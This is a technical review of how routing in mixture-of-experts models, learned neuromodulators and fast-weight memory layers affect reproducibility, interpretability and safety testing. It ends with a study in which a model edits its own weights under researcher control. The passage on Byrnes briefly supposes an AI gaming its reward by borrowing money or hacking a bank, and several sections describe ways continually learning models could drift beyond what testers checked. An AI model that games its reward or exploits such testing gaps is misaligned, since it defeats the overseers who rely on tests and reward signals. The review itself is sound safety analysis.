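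The two engines also gave the tokens different probabilities. Ma and colleagues measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence was 0.00154 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model from the same family. They then recorded which experts the inference engine used and made the training engine use the same ones. With this method, which they call routing replay, the MoE model's divergence fell to 0.00075.

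Fixing the choice of experts through replay removed about half of the MoE model's disagreement, and nearly nine tenths of its excess over the dense model. The remaining disagreement was about as large as rounding causes in a model without a router. Routing also accounted for most of the extreme cases, in which one engine gave a token more than twice the probability that the other did. These cases were about ten times as common in the MoE model as in the dense one, and replay reduced them to the dense model's level. The replay result is stronger evidence than the comparison between the two models, because it compares one model with itself, while the MoE and dense models differ in size as well as design.

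An MoE layer introduces additional rounding error when it sums the outputs of several experts. *From Expert Reduction to Behavioral Divergence* (2026) holds the experts, their weights and their outputs fixed, changes only the order of addition, and tracks the effect on later routing and the model's text.

Rounding differences can be avoided, though with trade-offs. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes software that runs MoE models in whole-number arithmetic, where the order of addition doesn't change the result. With this software, Qwen3-30B-A3B and the smaller OLMoE choose the same experts for the same input on every machine. The irreproducibility therefore comes from rounding, and the router amplifies it.

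### Other people's requests

A server usually processes many users' requests together in a batch. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues argued on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that batching is the main reason the same prompt can get different answers even when a model is set to always pick the most probable token. According to the post, as quoted by Willison (2025), the load on the server changes the batch size, which changes the result. The effect applies to nearly all language models that companies offer as a service, whether or not they have routers.

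*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a few models by keeping the prompt fixed, changing the batch around it, and counting the different responses. The researchers repeated this procedure five times for each model. The dense Qwen3-8B always gave the same response. The dense Qwen3-14B and the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B each gave two different responses, and the MoE model gpt-oss-20b gave 3.8 on average. This is weak evidence that routing makes batch dependence worse, because the models also differed in size, family and prompt, and the researchers didn't record which experts the MoE models used.

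Routing can also make a model's output depend on the other requests in its batch, even without rounding. Some MoE models limit how many tokens an expert may take from a batch, so a token can be dropped from an expert that other users' tokens have filled. In the reference version of Xin's small models, such a limit dropped about 1.2 per cent of assignments during training. Many commercial models have no such limit, but if a model kept one after training, its answers to one user would depend on other users' requests.

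A tester who gets one safe answer to a prompt has therefore seen only one of a small set of possible answers, and that set may differ on the machines that serve the public. Running each prompt several times, with the same software and load as in actual use, would reduce the problem. It is unclear how much the problem matters for safety, because these studies of numerical noise measured probabilities, the choice of experts and wording, but did not look for harmful behaviour.

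### When the weights change as well

Training further changes which experts the router selects. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after each reinforcement-learning update to Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, roughly 10 per cent of the experts activated for the same response were different. Rounding was not the main cause, because the update had changed the model itself.

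This volatility disrupted GRPO, a common training method that compares each token's probability before and after an update. The ratios between those probabilities varied so widely that training did not converge properly unless the researchers replayed the old routes. Their own method, GSPO, compares the probability of the whole response instead and worked without replay. They say this probability doesn't fluctuate drastically because the model keeps its general command of language whichever experts it uses. This is some evidence that many of the swaps have little effect on what the model writes.

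Swapping one expert for another can affect what the model learns even if the output stays the same. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which two experts produce identical outputs for the current token and carry equal weight. The model's next-token probabilities are the same whichever expert runs, so nobody can use them to tell which one did. But in training, only the expert that ran receives a direct correction from that token. If the two engines choose different experts, the correction goes to one that had no part in writing the response.

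*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) also argues that routing amplifies the mismatch between engines and worsens the problem of training on answers from an older version of the model. Jin and colleagues reduced the damage by discarding the 8 per cent of responses whose use of experts had shifted most. Combined with a standard correction that reweights tokens by their probabilities, this raised accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems by an average of 5.5 percentage points over the standard correction alone. Training collapsed after about 100 steps without any correction, but the standard correction was enough to prevent this. That correction does not use information about routes, so engineers can keep training stable without controlling the router.

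Xin's experiments provide the best-matched comparison between MoE and dense models, though on a very small scale. Xin trained models of 25 to 117 million weights and compared copies that differed only trivially, such as in how many processes shared the work or in the last digit of a single weight. In high-precision arithmetic, the predictions of the MoE copies ended up 80 per cent as far apart as those of two models that started from different random weights, compared with only 12 per cent for the dense copies. In lower precision, the figures were 81 per cent for the MoE copies and 58 per cent for the dense ones.

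The copies' routing decisions first diverged where the scores were nearly tied. After 16 training steps, the score gap was typically several hundred times smaller for decisions that had flipped than for those that had not. The differences then spread until 92 per cent of routing decisions differed, but the copies still predicted text equally well.

Xin also varied the number of experts from 8 to 64 while keeping total size constant. The share of near-ties rose from 2.7 to 23.3 per cent, and the share of decisions that differed at the end rose from 68 to essentially 100 per cent, but the outputs drifted no further apart. Xin infers that many small experts are largely interchangeable. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because a decision counted as different if even one chosen expert changed, and the 64-expert model chose 16 at a time.

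If larger models behave the same way, a developer who repeats a training run with the same recipe will get a model that performs equally well but needs its own safety tests, and a description of what each expert does in one copy will not apply to the other. However, the effect of changing the set-up depends on when the change is made. When Xin changed it 84 per cent of the way through training, the final predictions moved by only about 2 per cent of the yardstick.

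### What the experts do

Despite this instability, routing follows strong patterns. *SeqMoE* (2026) describes a small model that predicts which experts a language model will use for its next token from the experts it used for earlier tokens. With 11 guesses per layer, it found over 90 per cent of the 8 experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B used, whereas random guessing would find about 9 per cent. The predictor could not learn when the researchers shuffled the tokens, so the patterns depend on token order.

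The integer-arithmetic study found that a single repeated word uses only a few experts, very varied text uses almost all of them, and text from one user or on one subject falls in between. A test set drawn from a narrow range of subjects may therefore leave many experts almost untested. Testers can check for this by recording which experts run, but they can't test every combination, since there are about 1.4 trillion ways to choose 8 experts from 128 in a single layer.

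A router's choices would be easier to interpret if each expert had one recognisable subject, such as medicine or law. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this in *RouterInterp* with sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They then grouped descriptions of the features by meaning into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in one cluster, while 20 features picked at random would fall into about 16.6 clusters. On average, an expert's features fell into 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded both to a type of instruction in the C programming language and to herbs and spices.

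Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation and suggest two causes. Subjects that rarely appear together can share an expert without interfering with each other, and load balancing discourages the router from sending a long medical text to one medical expert. Predicting a single cluster per expert is rather strict, since with 50 clusters a true medical expert might well cover one cluster on anatomy and another on diseases. Even so, the averages are closer to what we would expect by chance than to what we would expect from experts with a single subject.

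The researchers then had a language model write a description of each expert from its features, and a second model use the description to predict when the router would choose that expert. They measured the predictions with the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and is 1 for perfect predictions. On gpt-oss-20b, the new method scored 0.49. An earlier method, which lists the tokens that most often go to each expert, scored 0.30, and always predicting "yes" would score 0.26. On OLMoE, the new method scored 0.60 and the old one 0.34. The new method is clearly better, but in one version of the gpt-oss-20b test, more than half of its positive predictions were wrong and it missed about a third of the actual uses.

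Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. Across 12 models and 58 concepts, they tested how well a single neuron could detect a concept such as a part of speech or a feature of computer code. Neurons inside experts did this better than neurons in dense models, and the advantage was larger in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion weights per token, did better than a dense model of the same total size. The researchers tested each expert only on tokens that the router had already sent to it, which may have improved the experts' results somewhat. In toy networks, Chaudhari and colleagues likewise found that experts packed fewer features into the same space than a dense network did. The MoE networks were slightly worse than the dense network at reconstructing their inputs,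 although this gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Herbst and colleagues also labelled whole experts, and most labels scored above 0.8. Many labels described narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in mathematical typesetting. Those scores are not comparable with the 0.49 because half of the test examples were positive, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. The positive examples were also ones on which the expert had its strongest effect. The same labelling method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b in Lasy and colleagues' own test.

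The two sets of findings are compatible because each neuron in an expert may have a fairly clear meaning while the expert as a whole does several unrelated jobs. A label can therefore accurately describe the text on which an expert is most active but leave out most of what the expert does. Someone who checks a list of labelled experts for a dangerous behaviour could miss it for this reason.

Harmful requests do not seem to have their own experts, at least in Mixtral. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, recorded the routes of ten harmless and ten harmful prompts through the model's 256 experts, which are split evenly across 32 layers. The busiest 176 experts accounted for 80 per cent of the routing for the harmless prompts, and the busiest 174 did so for the harmful ones. If all experts were used equally, it would take 205.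 For most experts, the shares of tokens received from the two groups differed by less than five percentage points, although a few experts received clearly more from one group. Twenty prompts are too few to rule out a rare route that only certain harmful requests take, but a monitor that looked only at which experts were running would probably have trouble telling the two groups apart.

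## Signals that control what a network learns

A router determines which parts of a network run, but it leaves the weights as they were. Other modulators act on learning, so their effects last. The Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, is the usual starting point. It says that a connection grows when the neurons at both its ends are active:

change in weight = activity before × activity after

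"Before" means the neuron that sends the signal and "after" the one that receives it. The rule strengthens whatever happens together, useful or not. A modulatory signal M(t) adds a third factor:

change in weight = M(t) × activity before × activity after

Suppose a connection has a strength of 0.30, the sending neuron's activity is 0.8 and the receiving neuron's is 0.5. The connection's strength changes by the product of the two activities, 0.40, multiplied by the signal M. If M is 0.5, the connection strengthens to 0.50. If M is 0, it stays at 0.30, and if M is −0.5, it weakens to 0.10. The network's input and output at that moment are the same in all three cases, but when the sending neuron's activity is 0.8 again later, it delivers 0.40, 0.24 or 0.08 to the receiving neuron, depending on what M was.

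A single M simplifies the biology. *Improving the adaptive and continuous learning capabilities of artificial neural networks* (2025) describes several neuromodulators that interact and contribute to the same task.

### A network that computes its own signal

For years, researchers could produce networks with modulated plasticity only by simulated evolution, which kept them small. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, trained them by gradient descent instead. The work is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still the clearest example of a network that controls its own learning. Each modulated connection has a fixed part and a changeable part:

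weight in use = w + α × H(t)

H(t + 1) = H(t) + M(t) × activity before × activity after

Training sets w and α, which then stay fixed. H starts at zero in every episode and stays between −1 and 1. With w = 0.2 and α = 0.5, for example, experience can move the connection's strength, w + αH, anywhere between −0.3 and 0.7, so it can reverse the connection's effect. M is one of the network's own outputs. In a second version, each connection keeps a fading record of recent joint activity and M multiplies that record, so a reward can affect connections that were active a moment earlier. This version is modeled on a finding from animal experiments, in which a potential change took hold only if dopamine arrived within about a second.

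In the main test, each episode used four new random patterns of 20 bits, one of which was the target. The network was repeatedly shown two of the patterns and had to answer whether the target was among them, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. It had about 15 trials to work out which pattern was the target. Both modulated versions learned to do this, while networks with unmodulated plasticity and ordinary recurrent networks failed. When the four patterns were the same in every episode, networks with unmodulated plasticity also learned the task, but more slowly. Modulation therefore seems to help most when a network has to memorise unfamiliar patterns and their value together.

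The gains on language were much smaller. Miconi and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has for the next word. Modulated plasticity lowered it from 104.3 to 102.5 in a small LSTM and from 62.5 to 61.4 in one with 24 million weights.

The researchers also plotted M in several successful networks. In one, M tended to go negative after a reward and positive after a penalty, and in another it did the opposite. Some of this difference may not matter, because if M and every α change sign together, H changes sign too, so α × H and the network's behavior stay the same. Someone who sees M turn negative therefore can't tell whether the network is strengthening or erasing what it learned without also looking at α. But the timing of M also differed between networks, which a change of sign can't explain, and Miconi and colleagues left open how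 these patterns produce learning.

### Masks and mixtures

In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) used a modulator to reduce catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to overwrite old skills as they learn new ones. In their system, ANML, a prediction network identifies an image while a second network receives the same image and produces a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply the signals entering the prediction network's final layer.

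The mask limits learning as well as activity because in gradient descent

change in weight = −learning rate × error signal × incoming activity

For a given error signal, a mask value of 0.1 reduces both a neuron's influence on the answer and the change in its outgoing weights to a tenth. Beaulieu and colleagues argue that controlling only learning would not be enough, because an agent could store chess and cycling skills in separate weights and still do both badly if both sets of weights drove its muscles at once.

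An average image activated 53 per cent of the neurons in the layer without the mask and 6 per cent with it. If two images activated neurons independently, they would share about 28 per cent of the layer without the mask and about a third of one per cent with it, so learning one image would disturb the other far less.

In each round of training, the prediction network learned one handwritten character in 20 steps, and the researchers then adjusted the starting weights of both networks to reduce errors on that character and on a sample of others. Afterwards they froze the modulatory network and everything in the prediction network except its final layer, which then learned 600 new characters one after another from 15 images each. ANML then recognised 63.8 per cent of images it had not seen. The best earlier method, which had no modulatory network, recognised 18.2 per cent, or 44.2 per cent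 in a variant that adjusted fewer weights. ANML reached 71 per cent when the training images came in random order, so learning the characters in sequence reduced its accuracy by only about a tenth.

NeuMoSync, from August 2026, does without a separate training stage for the modulator. Gradient descent trains the controller and the main network together while the tasks arrive. Razavi Rohani and colleagues keep two sets of weights, a fast set that learns from the current task and a slow set that is a running average of the fast one. For each neuron and each input, the controller mixes them:

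weights in use = a × fast weights + b × slow weights

Two other coefficients adjust the neuron's response to negative totals and its final output. The coefficient a also controls learning, because the error signal is multiplied by a on its way to the fast weights. Under plain gradient descent, halving a halves the change in the fast weights and quarters the effect of that change on the weights in use. When a = 0, the neuron's fast weights do not change in response to that input.

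In one benchmark, photographs had arbitrary labels that changed with every task, so the network could only memorise them. NeuMoSync averaged 64.7 per cent accuracy, against 38.2 per cent for the best competing method in the main comparison, which resets some neurons during training. The lead was narrower, 92.8 to 90.1 per cent, when the labels were meaningful but swapped places between tasks. NeuMoSync learned no faster than the other methods on these benchmarks when it started from random weights, so its advantage came from what it carried over from earlier tasks.

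The controller's signals followed a pattern that nobody had programmed. When the task changed and errors rose, the signal a fell sharply. The coefficient b stayed at zero for roughly the first 300 passes through the data, then rose as accuracy began to slip, and accuracy recovered. The timing doesn't prove that the slow weights caused the recovery, but networks without b lost some of their ability to keep learning. Anyone who watched only the first 300 passes would have concluded that the system never used its long-term memory.

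### Testing a network that goes on learning

Some modulators act only during training. In *Neuromodulated Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and colleagues (2018) evolved a small controller that sets each layer's learning rate. After training, the weights stay fixed and the controller is no longer used, so people will use the same network that was tested.

The other three designs can learn during use. In Backpropamine, H changes while w and α stay fixed. In ANML, the final layer changes while the modulator stays fixed. In NeuMoSync, the main network and the controller both change. Testing such a system measures its behavior before this learning, and the modulator then determines how later experience changes it.

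Suppose two networks have identical weights, including one connection of 0.30, and differ only in how they respond to a certain kind of experience. The first produces a modulating signal of M = 0.1 and the second produces M = −0.1. If the joint activity is 0.40 each time, each such experience raises the connection by 0.04 in the first network and lowers it by 0.04 in the second. After ten of them, the connection is 0.70 in the first and −0.10 in the second. A test that doesn't include that experience would give the same results for both networks, however many questions it contains.

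A network can also lose behaviour that it showed in a test. In one experiment, Razavi Rohani and colleagues gave NeuMoSync a store of 4,000 old examples to rehearse while it learned to recognise new classes of objects. It averaged 95.7 per cent accuracy on the last quarter of its tasks as it learned them, but by the end its accuracy on the tasks it had already seen was only 18.9 per cent. The researchers did not design NeuMoSync mainly to prevent forgetting, and several competing methods did worse. But a network that learned a safety rule as one of its early tasks could lose the rule in the same way.

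Testers can put a network through sequences of experience and retest it after each one. How easily they can undo the learning depends on the design. In Backpropamine's simpler version, holding M at zero stops further changes to the weights, and resetting H and the network's activity restores the tested system. The values of α also limit how far each connection can move, but the recurrent layer in the pattern task has 40,000 connections, far too many to test in combination. With NeuMoSync, undoing the learning requires a saved copy of the whole system, including the controller.

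### Evidence from outside the training task

ANML provides some encouraging evidence that a learned modulator can work outside the conditions it was trained on. Its modulatory network was trained on runs of only 20 updates and on none of the 600 test characters, yet it held forgetting to a low level over 9,000 updates. However, the test characters came from the same collection as the training characters, so the kind of task had not changed.

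Wilson and colleagues tested their controllers somewhat further from the conditions they were evolved in. They evolved them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and judged them after 20 passes through the data. The best controllers still worked well over 50 passes. They also worked without changes on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each. They beat the standard methods they were built on in the two larger of three networks, but in the smallest, one of them reached a lower training accuracy than its standard counterpart.

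The same experiments also showed that the controller could miss large changes in the network. The researchers capped its inputs at 1 because weights rarely exceed that size. Early in a run on CIFAR-10, the task for which the controller had evolved, the constant offsets in the final layer grew past the cap, and the controller could no longer detect how large they were. Training still went well, but the controller could not respond to any growth beyond the cap.

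ANML did much worse when Razavi Rohani and colleagues tried it on other kinds of task. It scored 14.3 per cent with arbitrary labels, against 64.7 for their own system, NeuMoSync, and 30.4 per cent with swapped labels, against 92.8. ANML was slightly ahead on two benchmarks that only introduced new classes. It was pretrained separately on each benchmark, so the results show the limits of the method more than how one trained modulator performs in a new setting. The comparison also measured how well networks learn new tasks, whereas ANML is designed to protect old ones. Even so, a modulator that protects memories well may be a poor choice when old associations have to change.

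All four groups measured accuracy, reward or perplexity. None tried to teach a network something harmful to see whether its modulator would hinder the learning, so there is little basis for relying on a learned modulator to protect safe behaviour.

### Byrnes's two subsystems

In these designs, evolution or gradient descent produced the modulator. People could instead design the training signals themselves and keep them separate from the learner. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, thinks the brain has roughly this structure, with evolution as the designer. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research explains and argues for this model in the magazine Asterisk.

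Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and by his estimate makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain. It produces little of use at birth and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate. It runs reflexes and sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. On this view, squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social skills largely because their steering subsystems send different signals to similar learning subsystems.

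People feel shame when they make a mistake in front of someone they admire, even though the steering subsystem has no concept of a colleague or a reputation. To explain this, Byrnes proposes circuits in the learning subsystem that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal from whatever the learning subsystem currently represents, and connections that don't improve the prediction weaken. For example, babies laugh when something seems slightly dangerous but basically safe, as in tickling. An assessor that learns to predict this response could later react to a joke, which the steering subsystem could not recognise by itself. Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of these assessors.

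Several findings fit the model. Marblestone cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had stored many specific instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so even a fly seems to have many Ms.

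In songbirds, a dopamine signal that guides learning changes with the social situation. When a young bird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the song it is copying. When it sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals and the song stops changing. Someone who recorded the bird only during courtship would not observe it learning.

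### A place for human control

If an AI system had this structure, people could focus their oversight on its smaller part. Engineers would write the steering code, so they could read it, prevent the learner from altering it and pause learning by switching the signals off. ANML shows that a fixed modulator can govern a network that keeps learning. But a small modulator is not necessarily readable. NeuMoSync's controller has only 0.002 per cent of the weights in the largest versions, but those weights were learned in training rather than written by engineers.

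*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, gives another reason to work on training signals. A reward function does not depend on the hardware that implements it, so engineers could transfer one from brains to machines more directly than a circuit. Mineault and colleagues are particularly interested in rewards that shrink as a need is met, as the reward of drinking water does when thirst is quenched. An AI with this kind of reward for making paperclips would gain less and less from making more, whereas one with an unlimited reward would always gain. Marblestone co-wrote the roadmap, so its interest in this approach is not independent support for his essay.

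A learner may still learn the wrong thing from a well-intended signal. If the steering code rewards an AI whenever a person smiles, the rewards fit "help people" and "make people smile" equally well until the two goals conflict. Byrnes gives the example of a reward for increasing a bank balance, which would work until the AI became capable enough to borrow money or hack the bank. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that almost nobody in brain-inspired AI studies the reward function itself, and he considers it an open question which reward function would make an AI care about human welfare. Thought Assessors also complicate the case for control, because part of the link between a signal and its meaning lies in the large learned subsystem, so inspecting the steering code would not be enough.

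Engineers also can't copy the brain's reward function, because nobody knows what it is. Mineault and colleagues describe it as internal, made up of many drives, and changing over a lifetime. How learned rewards, such as money, grow out of innate ones is still unknown. Neural recordings have been a poor guide even to simpler objectives. In one study that the roadmap cites, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses to podcasts equally well, so the recordings could not show which objective was closer to the brain's. Across nine sets of visual data, the match between artificial networks and brains had hardly improved in six years. The roadmap also advises against an exact copy, since human drives include aggression and the pursuit of power.

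Marblestone calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details" and thinks that testing it properly would take large brain-mapping projects and several years. The division between the subsystems isn't absolute, because the steering subsystem has some plasticity and the cortex has some structure from the start. Byrnes also expects general intelligence to come from brain-like systems that learn continuously, not from large language models. Marblestone acknowledges that if language models can reach general intelligence without learning this way, the theory has little to offer AI safety. He also acknowledges that even a complete account of how the brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

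## Language models that rewrite a memory while they run

Most large language models keep their trained weights fixed during use, so they do not learn continuously in the way Byrnes has in mind. But some contain layers with extra weights, called fast weights, that change with every token. The idea goes back to Schmidhuber's 1992 proposal that one network could change the weights of another.

### A matrix that stores associations

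Most language models use the standard transformer design. Each attention layer in a transformer turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a key, a value and a query. The key works like an address, and the value is the content stored there. The layer uses a token's query to find earlier tokens with similar keys. It keeps every earlier key and value, so its memory grows with the text.

Linear attention replaces the growing store with a matrix S of fixed size. To store a value v under a key k, the layer adds the product v·kᵀ to S. This is a Hebbian update, with the key as the input activity and the value as the output activity. To read the memory, the layer multiplies S by the query. *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) explains that the layer never removes anything, so associations increasingly interfere with one another as the text gets longer.

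The delta rule reduces the interference. The layer first reads what S already returns for the key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value. Gated DeltaNet combines this rule with forgetting:

S(t) = α · S(t−1) · (I − β·k·kᵀ) + β·v·kᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves anything it multiplies unchanged. The gates α and β each lie between 0 and 1. The retention gate α sets how much of the whole memory is kept at each step, and the write gate β sets how far the new value replaces the old one stored under the key k. If k has length 1, β = 1 replaces the old value completely and β = 0 writes nothing. The layer computes both gates from the current token, so together they are its modulatory signal.

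*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) points out that, without forgetting, each write is one step of gradient descent on the gap between S·k and v. The layer therefore learns as it runs, with β as its learning rate.

Suppose that keys and values are single numbers, with k = v = 1, α = 1 and S starting at 0. The rule then becomes

new S = old S + β · (1 − old S)

Three writes at β = 0.5 bring S to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. Three writes at β = 0.01 bring it only to about 0.03. The same text leaves a different memory because the gate, β, was different. A later query of 1 returns 0.875 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second.

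The retention gate works like the forget gate of an LSTM. Even at α = 0.999 per token, the layer keeps less than 1 per cent of a stored value after 5,000 tokens. An instruction at the start of a long conversation could therefore fade from the layer unless later text renewed it.

The delta rule also doesn't remove interference entirely. Suppose a layer stores the value 1 under the key (1, 0) and then the value 0 under the key (0.6, 0.8), with α = β = 1. After the second write, the first key returns 0.64 instead of 1, because the two keys overlap.

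The open Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights mix Gated DeltaNet layers with ordinary attention layers, according to *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026). The attention layers can still look up earlier tokens directly, so the model may be able to retrieve a fact that has faded from the matrix.

### Finer gates, and gates that read the memory

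Each Gated DeltaNet layer contains several of these memories in parallel, called heads, and each head has one α and one β. Kimi Delta Attention, a later design, gives each element of the key its own α, so a head can forget some kinds of content faster than others. Gated DeltaNet-2 also splits β into an erase gate with one number per key element and a write gate with one number per value element. With 128-element keys and values, the modulatory signal grows from 2 numbers per head per token in Gated DeltaNet to 384 in Gated DeltaNet-2.

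No design has clearly outperformed the others. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared them in research models with 1.3 billion weights. Gated DeltaNet-2 had the best overall results, with the clearest gains in finding one of several competing facts in a long text. Cerruti and colleagues trained smaller models, with 350 million weights, and found that Kimi Delta Attention predicted text best and Gated DeltaNet trained fastest.

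The gates in all these designs depend on the current token's representation, which may carry information from earlier layers, but not on the memory they control. *SDG* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) added a gate that does depend on the memory. After each block of 64 tokens, the layer subtracts the memory at the start of the block from the current memory and uses the difference to compute a separate retention factor for each entry in the matrix. The factors affect only later blocks, because the layer has already produced its outputs for the current one.

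In models with 1.3 billion weights, this state-dependent gating improved text prediction and average scores for retrieving information from real documents in all four designs tested. Results on reasoning and on other long-text tasks were mixed.

The change makes the layer somewhat harder to predict. An analyst who has the token representations can calculate every ordinary gate in a layer without knowing what its memory holds, but state-dependent gates require calculating the memory as well, because past writes affect future forgetting. Adding a few words to the start of a prompt could also change what the layer forgets, because it shifts the boundaries between blocks.

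### Memories that influence their own learning

The delta rule already writes more when the memory is further from the new value. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, developed this into a measure of surprise. Their memory is a small neural network that keeps training during use, while the rest of the model's weights stay fixed. At each token, it changes as follows:

change(t) = η · change(t−1) − θ · gradient of the error

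memory(t) = (1 − f) · memory(t−1) + change(t)

The error is the squared difference between what the memory returns for the key and the actual value. The gate η sets how long a surprise has an effect, θ sets how strongly a new surprise counts, and f sets how much the memory forgets. All three depend on the current token.

If the memory is a single number m and the key and value are both 1, the gradient is 2(m − 1). At θ = 0.1, an empty memory (m = 0) changes by 0.2, while one that already holds 0.9 changes by 0.02. With η = 0.5, half the earlier change carries over to the next token, even if that token is not surprising. Behrouz and colleagues added this carry-over because the text just after a surprising event may be worth remembering too.

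A sentence can therefore change the memory strongly if it comes early in a conversation and only weakly if it comes later, when the memory already holds much the same content. The Titans models in the paper are research models with 170 to 760 million weights, far smaller than the largest Qwen3.5 models.

Hope, a research design from Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, goes a step further, because its memory helps to set its own update rule. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionHOPE*, adapted the idea to image recognition and used a simpler version with five memories. One stores content, two produce the keys and values, and two set the learning rate and the retention. For each piece of an image, x, the model computes

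key = M_k · x and value = M_v · x

and gets the learning rate and retention from x in a similar way. It then updates all five memories by the same rule. Each update changes both what the model has stored and how it will store the next piece. In the general form from the start of the report, the modulator g itself changes during use.

This feedback can become unstable. When Peng and colleagues removed their cap on the learning rate, the numbers diverged early in training. They proved that, with the full set of limits, the memories cannot grow in size as the model scans an image. Self-modification improved accuracy modestly, from 81.7 per cent when only the content memory adapted to 82.3 per cent when all five memories did. The experiment shows that a self-modifying memory may need explicit limits, but not that the original Hope is unstable, because Hope's memories have a different structure.

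Hope also has blocks of weights that update at different speeds. The fast blocks adapt and forget quickly, while the slow ones hold knowledge for longer and can partly restore what the fast ones lose. Short tests could miss the slow changes. For example, if a block updates once every 100,000 tokens, a 10,000-token test ends before its first update.

### When the memory is wiped

Test-time training updates a model's state or weights during use. Behrouz and colleagues note in *Nested Learning* that the knowledge a model gains this way usually disappears once the current text is removed. They class test-time training as a form of in-context learning, the ability of language models to adapt to the text they are given.

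If a developer resets the memory before every conversation, the whole conversation so far counts as the input, as it does for an ordinary transformer. Testers can therefore reproduce a bad response by replaying the conversation, unless the rounding effects described earlier change the output.

Fast weights of this kind can still have hidden modes. A long conversation may bring the memory into a state that no short test reached, such as one where an early instruction has faded. But the model in use is the same one that was tested, and testers can look for such states by running longer and more varied conversations.

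That is no longer true if the memory carries over from one conversation to the next, or if the trained weights change. Users then interact with a different model from the one testers examined. Two users who ask the same question in a new conversation may get different answers because of what each discussed last week. To reproduce a failure, an investigator needs the saved state as well as the conversation.

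*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies changes to models partly by how long the changes last. Temporary weight updates need an explicit rollback after use, and developers may need to verify that the rollback restores the original weights. Updates that accumulate without a planned end are harder to regulate, because nobody can specify the final model in advance. These updates may call for logging and continued monitoring.

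### A model that edited its own weights

In November 2026, Fan and colleagues reported that the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model could improve itself by making lasting edits to its own trained weights. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice maths problems and could write code to read and change a copy of its weights. It could run itself 20 times, for example to compare the edited and original versions on the same problems. The researchers blocked gradients and optimisers, so every change had to come from the model's own reasoning.

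In the main series, the researchers' software tested each finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. The model submitted its edit in three of the eight sessions and withdrew it in the other five. The researchers tested the submitted edits on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem. The original model scored 57.2 per cent. The edit from the second session raised this by 4.0 percentage points and the edit from the eighth by 6.6.

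The best edit was a change to the memory gates. In Gated DeltaNet, the retention gate has the form

α = exp( −c · softplus(z + δ) )

where c is a positive number, z depends on the current token, δ is a constant called the time-step bias, and softplus is a curve that is always positive and always rises. The model raised δ by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. This lowers α for every token, so the memory fades faster, by a factor of up to about 1.65. At that maximum, a gate of 0.99 falls to about 0.984, and the share of a stored value left after 100 tokens falls from 37 to 19 per cent.

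After this edit, fewer answers reached the limit of 16,384 tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated a single sentence 549 times until it hit that limit. Faster forgetting may have helped the model escape such loops by weakening its memory of the repeated text, though the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm this.

An earlier edit, from a series without the reserved test, was much more targeted. The model compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, found a direction that separated them, and weakened that direction by 5 per cent in two matrices of one layer. This change to ordinary weights raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, less than the uniform shift in a modulatory signal, although the two series also differed in how the model could test its edits.

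The model could also repair damage. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which reduced accuracy from 58.5 per cent to zero. The model found the damaged matrix, in which one weight was 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices, which raised accuracy to 33 per cent. Capping only the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55 per cent. The repair also restored most of the damaged copy's ability to answer questions about images, although the model had tested the repair only on text.

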